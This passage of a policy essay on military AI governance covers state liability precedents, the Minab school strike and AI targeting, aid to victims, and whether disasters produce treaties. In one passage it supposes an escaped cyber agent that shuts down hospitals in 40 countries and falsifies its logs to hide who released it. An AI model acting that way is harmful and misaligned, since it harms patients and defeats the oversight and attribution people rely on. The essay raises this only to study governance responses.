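The Navy used the logs to establish what had happened, finished its investigation within a month and published a censored version in August. The findings didn't oblige anyone to pay, and the families waited until 1996 for a settlement. Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. Under the settlement, the United States admitted no legal liability but paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims: $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others.

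### The satellite that fell on Canada

On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge, almost empty area. Canadian and American teams searched for it for months. Canada spent about C$14 million, claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union, and accepted C$3 million in 1981.

Canada relied mainly on the 1972 Liability Convention, which makes a state absolutely liable for damage on the ground caused by an object it launches into space. Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, or find out why the satellite had failed. It still got only half of its claim. The convention defines damage as harm to people and property, which left room to argue about the cost of cleaning up wilderness. If talks fail, a commission can rule on a claim, but the ruling is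 binding only if both states have agreed to this.

A similar rule for military AI would avoid the worst problem of evidence. In the case of the transport ship, state B would need to show only that state A's missile sank it, and A could keep its software secret. But A could then pay without telling anyone what went wrong, so a safety inquiry would have to accompany the rule.

The rule would suit harm done in peacetime or to countries outside a war. States at war would almost certainly refuse it, since the law of war permits some harm to civilians in lawful attacks and no government will accept an open-ended bill for that harm. Lawyers have proposed a wartime version under the name "war torts", but no state has adopted one. The rule should also apply whether or not the weapon was autonomous, because otherwise a state could avoid paying by giving an officer a nominal role, such as pressing a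 button.

### Is there an accountability gap?

Under the law of state responsibility, a state must make full reparation if its conduct breaches an international obligation. It is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. GC REAIM applies the same principle to AI, holding a state accountable for any action that originates in its apparatus, even if an autonomous system carried it out.

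Individuals are harder to hold responsible. Commanders are responsible for crimes by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. According to GC REAIM, this doctrine concerns authority over human beings and should not be extended to machines. An operator commits a war crime only if they have the required state of mind. International law imposes no direct liability on companies.

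Critics say autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon did, because its programmers could not foresee the act, the commander did not choose it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The usual reply is that the state is still answerable.

The reply is correct, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. A state owes reparation only for a breach of international law, and an attack that kills civilians because of an honest and reasonable mistake may not be one. Even after a breach, the victims' government may find no court with jurisdiction, and foreign courts normally can't hear claims over another state's military operations.

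The gap is not new. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) recalls an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Washington called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". The 2015 strike hit a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières, which asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. The commission, a standing body, needs the consent of the states involved, and the United States and Afghanistan did not give it. The US military disciplined 16 people without criminal charges and offered families $6,000 for each person killed, a small fraction of what the Iran Air families received.

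### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab is a good test of these rules, because the Pentagon was using AI in its targeting and several bodies have investigated.

It took little more than a week to establish which state was responsible, and doing so did not require American logs. On 7 March 2026 President Trump blamed Iran without offering evidence. ProPublica reports that the next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

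The cause is much less clear from outside. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of the Pentagon inquiry. In 2019 an analyst noted that the site had changed, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times later, but no one corrected its entry.

Accounts differ on how much the Maven targeting system contributed to the Minab school strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and others blame the people who had compiled the target lists over the years. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express), which draws on Bloomberg, also lists compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures, but finds no proof that AI chose the school.

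These accounts are compatible. People may have misclassified the building years ago, and software may then have moved it up a list so quickly that nobody checked it again. Maven's records could settle this if they show when the school entered the list, how the software ranked it, and how long anyone examined it before approving the strike. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the target and whether a person had verified it.

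In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it, according to the mission. The mission considered this reckless rather than merely negligent, because the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. This differs from the press accounts, because if planners were acting on a report about a commander, an old database entry is only part of the explanation.

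If the mission's findings are correct, the United States owes reparation regardless of Maven's role. A criminal case against an individual would be much harder, since an operator who believed the building was a naval facility did not intend to attack a school. Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the International Criminal Court.

None of this has yet produced a payment or an admission. The mission's report is not binding, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the State Department gave it no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission. By mid-September the Pentagon had not published the findings of its own inquiry. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the inquiry was to include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike, and that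 the Pentagon had drastically cut back its office for preventing such errors. Secrecy and the lack of a court with jurisdiction have protected the United States far more than any uncertainty about who is responsible for a machine's actions. It could still pay the families without admitting liability, as it did in 1996.

### Help without waiting for blame

Victims need help before an investigation ends. Under Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that believes it has suffered a chemical attack can ask the OPCW for help, such as antidotes, protective clothing and decontamination equipment. The Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and normally report within another 72, but can send emergency help immediately if victims urgently need it. The Executive Council can approve further help by a simple majority. Each member promises in advance to contribute money,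 sign a supply agreement or declare what help it could offer.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a much weaker clause. Article VII requires members to help a state only if the Security Council decides that a violation of the convention has put that state in danger. Any permanent member can veto that decision, perhaps to protect itself or an ally, and a state with a spreading disease would have to wait while diplomats argued about the cause of the outbreak.

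A clause for military AI should follow the chemical model and leave out fault. Besides doctors, a state might need engineers to remove a malicious agent from hospital networks. It might also need the shut-off codes for unexploded munitions whose sensors still work. Only the owner or supplier is likely to have those codes.

The CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which the United States, Russia and China have all accepted, is a precedent. Parties must record, as far as practicable, what explosive weapons they used and where, and share this after the fighting to help with clearance. Adding software versions and shut-off procedures to these records would be a fairly small extension. A government may still hold back codes that would also disarm its working weapons, so designers would have to give each munition its own code.

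### Which form could do which job

Two rivals could use confidence-building measures to exchange evidence. They could agree in advance who receives requests for data, and let each other's engineers watch the faulty software run again. Neither would have to accept blame, but either could refuse to share embarrassing evidence.

Preserving the evidence belongs among risk-reduction measures. A defence ministry can order its forces to keep logs and set aside an unrepaired copy of the system, and can write the same duties into suppliers' contracts. It has a reason to do this even if other states do not, because it needs the evidence to fix its own weapons. It could also publish a scale of payments for civilian victims, so that families would not have to negotiate over each death.

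Arrangements suit assistance and technical fact-finding. Members could agree on a common format for logs, keep a list of engineers ready to travel, and pool money for emergencies. The UN Secretary-General's mechanism similarly rests on a 1987 General Assembly resolution rather than its own treaty. The Assembly could ask for an AI version by majority vote, although investigators would need permission to enter a country or access a server.

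Compulsory access, binding findings of responsibility and absolute liability would need a treaty. Access is the least likely of these, because it would expose the software. Liability for peacetime accidents may be easier to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted absolute liability for damage their satellites caused on the ground in the early 1970s, when they launched most of the world's satellites and would have expected to pay most of the claims. Each was also at risk from the other's satellites, much as American and Chinese ships are now at risk from each other's drones.

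## Would a catastrophe lead to stronger rules?

Governments sometimes agree on rules before they need them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted liability for falling satellites years before the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 came down on Canada. Many people expect military AI to be different, with states accepting strict limits only after a disaster. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, finds that the response to AI is already reactive.

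The usual account of why shocks matter comes from studies of American politics. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when officials notice a problem, specialists have a solution ready and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. A disaster draws officials' attention to a problem and opens what he called a policy window. The window soon closes, as news coverage shifts or people see what the solution would cost, so specialists need a proposal ready before it opens.

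Change is harder to achieve between states than within one, because a legislature can outvote the opponents of a law but a government can usually refuse a treaty. Slow harm may also never create an opportunity for change. *Architecture Without an Architect?* points out that action on the climate crisis is still difficult even though scientists largely agree about it. If targeting software wrongly killed a few civilians every week for years, it might do more harm than a single disaster but prompt less change.

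### Four shocks that led to rules

| Shock | What followed | Interval | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline and partial nuclear test ban | 8 and 9 months | Years of test-ban talks and a Western draft |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | Voluntary guidelines |
| Ghouta sarin attack, August 2013 | Syria joins the Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 days | The convention itself, open since 1993 |
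| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Security Council Resolution 1540 | 31 months | A related resolution, but no full draft |

The Cuban missile crisis gave new force to test-ban talks that had begun in 1958 and collapsed in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union carried out 31 tests in three months in 1961, and the United States resumed atmospheric testing the following April. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a treaty that would ban tests everywhere except underground. The Soviet Union refused it, then signed a very similar text a year later. Fear of fallout had also been growing since the 1950s, so the crisis was not the only cause of the treaty. Teaching American History's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that the crisis led to no attempt at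 a disarmament treaty.

The Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the Chernobyl accident. On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's governing board called for two conventions, and experts from 62 countries drafted them within five weeks, according to the IAEA. They started from guidelines that the agency had issued in 1984 and 1985 in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The larger accident at Chernobyl persuaded governments to make that text binding.

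The conventions went little further than the guidelines. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that several governments wanted a duty to disclose accidents with nuclear weapons. The Netherlands wanted states to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant. The conference referred these ideas to the agency's board. *Nuclear Power Safety* (1988), by the US Congress's auditors, points out that neither convention dealt with preventing accidents. States did not adopt a convention on nuclear safety until 1994.

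Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention while the United States was threatening to bomb the country over the sarin attack in Ghouta. Russia wanted to spare its ally, and it agreed with the United States on a plan to remove the weapons. The ban already existed, so Syria only had to accede to it. Syria then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some capability and used sarin again in 2017.

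Resolution 1540 requires every UN member to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by armed groups, and to control the materials needed to make them. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004, after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's network for selling nuclear equipment had made the subject more urgent. The Council had acted much faster on terrorists' funding, ordering all states to cut it off 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In that case, it could borrow from a 1999 convention on the subject.

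### Two shocks that did not

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed well over 100,000 people. Ten months later, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new UN commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons first.

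Each government had a sound reason to refuse the other's plan. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make them. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that others were keeping the ban. The commission failed to agree over the next three years, according to the IAEA's *Years in Review*, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

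COVID-19 killed at least 20 million people and cost the world more than $10 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026). The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began work on a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025 by postponing the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the medicines developed from them. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), richer countries want fast access to genetic data so that companies can develop vaccines, while poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive the products if they hand over the data.

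A ninth round of talks on the annex to the WHO's pandemic agreement ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text. Negotiators plan three more rounds before the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). States can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect (CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). By contrast, the amendments that WHO members made to their existing health regulations in June 2024 have been in force since September 2025. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

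A system for sharing reports of AI failures could face the same dispute as the annex. A state that reports a fault helps everyone who uses the same software, and it may refuse to report unless the supplier promises to give it the fix.

### What made the difference

Whether a catastrophe leads to stronger rules seems to depend on a clear cause, a danger that the main powers share, an existing text, and the consent of those powers. Six well-known cases can't prove this, but they suggest that some of these conditions matter more than others.

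Knowing who caused a catastrophe matters less than one might expect. Everyone knew who had bombed Hiroshima, but that didn't help countries agree to control nuclear weapons. Russia helped to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons even though it never accepted that the Syrian government was behind the Ghouta attack. Having a text already drafted speeds up agreement considerably, as the Security Council's two resolutions show, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. The Baruch Plan was ready within a year of Hiroshima and still failed.

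The leading powers consented in all four successes because they had to give up little under the new rules. The test ban let them keep testing underground, and the 1986 conventions left them in charge of their own reactors. In the Syrian case only Syria gave up weapons, and Resolution 1540 was aimed at armed groups. Baruch's plan, by contrast, would have required major concessions from both superpowers. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding duty to improve the safety of old reactors, which would have been expensive. In 2015 the parties to the nuclear safety convention settled for a declaration without legal force.

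Rules written in a hurry also tend to deal with warning and rescue, because nobody yet knows enough about prevention. John Ahearne, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said after Fukushima that the lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had taken several years of analysis, according to Diplomatic Courier. The IAEA's expert advisers blamed Chernobyl mostly on the operators in 1986, but gave much more weight to the reactor's design in 1992. A safety treaty written in the summer of 1986 might have required better training without requiring changes to the dangerous design.

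### Three kinds of AI catastrophe

A naval clash seems the most likely of the three to produce restraint. If an uncrewed vessel sinks a transport ship and kills 200 people, both navies can see that their own sailors could be next. They could also build on existing texts, including the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the American proposals to extend such rules to uncrewed craft. Only two governments need to agree, and they would give up little by accepting a minimum distance between vessels.

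Even after a catastrophe, stronger rules could take a long time. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, the United States and China took 13 years to sign their memorandum on encounters. Fujimoto and Benz describe a further difficulty that is specific to AI. A state may be unable to explain convincingly why its system failed, or to guarantee that it won't fail again, so they want rivals to set up communication protocols before they deploy autonomous weapons. If the navies did agree on new rules, they would probably also order more uncrewed vessels, since a disaster that kills sailors is a reason to put fewer of them at sea.

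The response to a mass killing by drones would depend on who sent them. If an armed group killed thousands of people in a city, every major power would feel threatened, and the Security Council could copy much of Resolution 1540. The Council might require all states to control the sale of autonomous munitions and guard their stocks. If a permanent member or its ally had sent the drones, that member would probably veto a resolution.

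If the drones had also won a battle, other armies would copy them before anyone banned them. Germany's first large chlorine attack, in April 1915, killed many soldiers and opened a gap in the Allied line. Britain used gas five months later, but states did not sign the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war, until ten years after the attack. A government shocked by a drone massacre would also want defences, and the fastest way to defend against a swarm may be to deploy its own.

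An escaped cyber agent that shut down hospitals in 40 countries would threaten everyone, including the state that released it, and this shared threat would favour stronger rules. Other conditions would make agreement difficult. It might take months to establish who released the agent, especially if it had falsified its logs. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, and the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia eight months later, but no treaty on military cyber weapons followed. The easiest rule to adopt would be a duty to notify other states of incidents, because the United States and China have already announced a channel for AI incidents. Limits on the agents themselves would require the leading powers to give up much more, and each might conclude that it needed better agents instead.

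### When a warning speeds up the race

Some theorists doubt that even a terrible accident would slow the development of the most advanced AI. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the finance scholar David Tan models two players racing to deploy AI that can do all the mental work people can. The first to succeed takes nearly the whole prize, and a disaster ruins both players, whoever causes it.

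An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. The first state to deploy gains 100 if all goes well, and the other gains nothing. Whichever state deploys, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 1,000. A state that deploys therefore loses 10 on average (90 per cent of 100, minus 10 per cent of 1,000), while a state that waits as its rival deploys loses 100 on average. The state therefore chooses to deploy, despite the expected loss.

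Now suppose that a smaller accident convinces both states that a disaster would mean a loss of 10,000 for each. A state's expected loss is 910 if it deploys now and 1,000 if it waits. Deploying is still better by 90, so the accident hasn't changed the incentive to deploy. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the comparison because the state faces the same risk of disaster either way.

The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy whatever happens. If both states held back, each would lose nothing instead of 10. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose, before the race starts, whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. A warning could therefore help if each state could see the other stopping, so it is worth preparing the means of verification in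 advance.

Tan's assumptions fit ordinary weapons less well. A navy that fields a faulty vessel may lose its own ships while its rival loses nothing, so the losses on the two sides do not cancel out. Tan's remedies are to penalize heavily the player that causes a disaster, or to share the prize so that coming second is less frightening.

### What states could agree in advance

Governments could agree on part of their response to a disaster before it happens, when nobody knows whose weapon will fail. The simplest step is a right to call an emergency meeting. The CCW's parties normally meet only once a year. A better rule would let any five parties call a meeting within ten days, with the incident and immediate precautions on the agenda. Two rivals could make a similar promise to each other as a confidence-building measure.

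The members of an arrangement could review every serious incident after six months and again after three years. The early review would deal with urgent repairs, and the later one would let members correct a mistaken first diagnosis, such as the first diagnosis of Chernobyl.

States could also promise to suspend a type of system until its owner has found the fault. Civil aviation provides a model. In March 2019 regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. China acted within a day of the second crash, and the United States acted two days after China. None had grounded the aircraft after the first crash, more than four months earlier. A rule that automatically grounded it then might have saved the passengers on the second flight.

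A military version would have to be limited to peacetime. Each side could promise that, after an incident, it would withdraw the type of vessel involved from disputed waters for 30 days. If only the owner had to withdraw, its rival would have a reason to stage an incident. This danger would be smaller if both sides withdrew comparable vessels.

Treaties can also include procedures for tightening their rules. If parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote to speed up cuts to chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all parties without further ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members used this procedure in November 2019 to add such agents to the lists. Russia, which Britain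 blamed for the attack, joined the consensus.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could go further and include a stricter annex that takes effect only if a listed event occurs. If an autonomous weapon killed more than 50 civilians in peacetime, for example, the annex might apply for one year unless two-thirds of the parties voted to cancel it. The trigger should be something people can establish within days, such as the number of deaths, rather than a state's intent. Delay usually favours opponents of new rules, who can simply withhold their consent, but under the annex they would need votes to stop the rules. A major power could still leave the treaty, or refuse to join because of the annex, since a defence ministry would find ordinary limits on the weapon easier to accept than a clause whose consequences it cannot predict.

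### Too late or too early

Waiting for a disaster is a policy choice that could kill people who have no say in it. It also relies on governments still being able to act afterwards, and a nuclear war might leave nobody able to negotiate. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI as the necessary hardware spreads, training methods improve and companies release dangerous models. Because governments might not recognise when this happens, he recommends cheap measures now that would preserve their ability to restrain AI later.

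One argument against early rules is that they often target the wrong technology. CNAS notes that delegates at The Hague in 1899 did not foresee how hard it would be to defend against attack from the air. States also did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them. A rule written in 2020 about drones with a pilot in control would have missed much of what matters now.

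Before a weapon is in service, states know little about it, but a ban is easier to accept because they have no stocks to destroy and few officers whose careers depend on it. Once it is in service, they understand it better but have more to give up. CNAS suggests that early bans work better when they cover a weapon's intended purpose, as the blinding laser ban does, rather than technical details that may change. If so, a ban on weapons that find and attack people should stay relevant longer than a ban on a particular kind of software.

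Governments can also prepare rules without adopting them yet. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open questions how a warning can lead to useful change, and whether researchers could stage controlled scenarios convincing enough to serve as a warning. A staged failure on a test range would alarm ministers less than a real one, but it would show them which provisions were missing from their rules.

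Governments have little time to add to a draft during a crisis, so what they leave out beforehand matters. If a disaster happened in 2027, the CCW expert group's September elements would be the obvious text to make binding, but they no longer mention traceability, which investigators would need. Governments that want it restored could write the missing clauses now and agree on them among themselves, as the IAEA's members did with their guidelines before Chernobyl.
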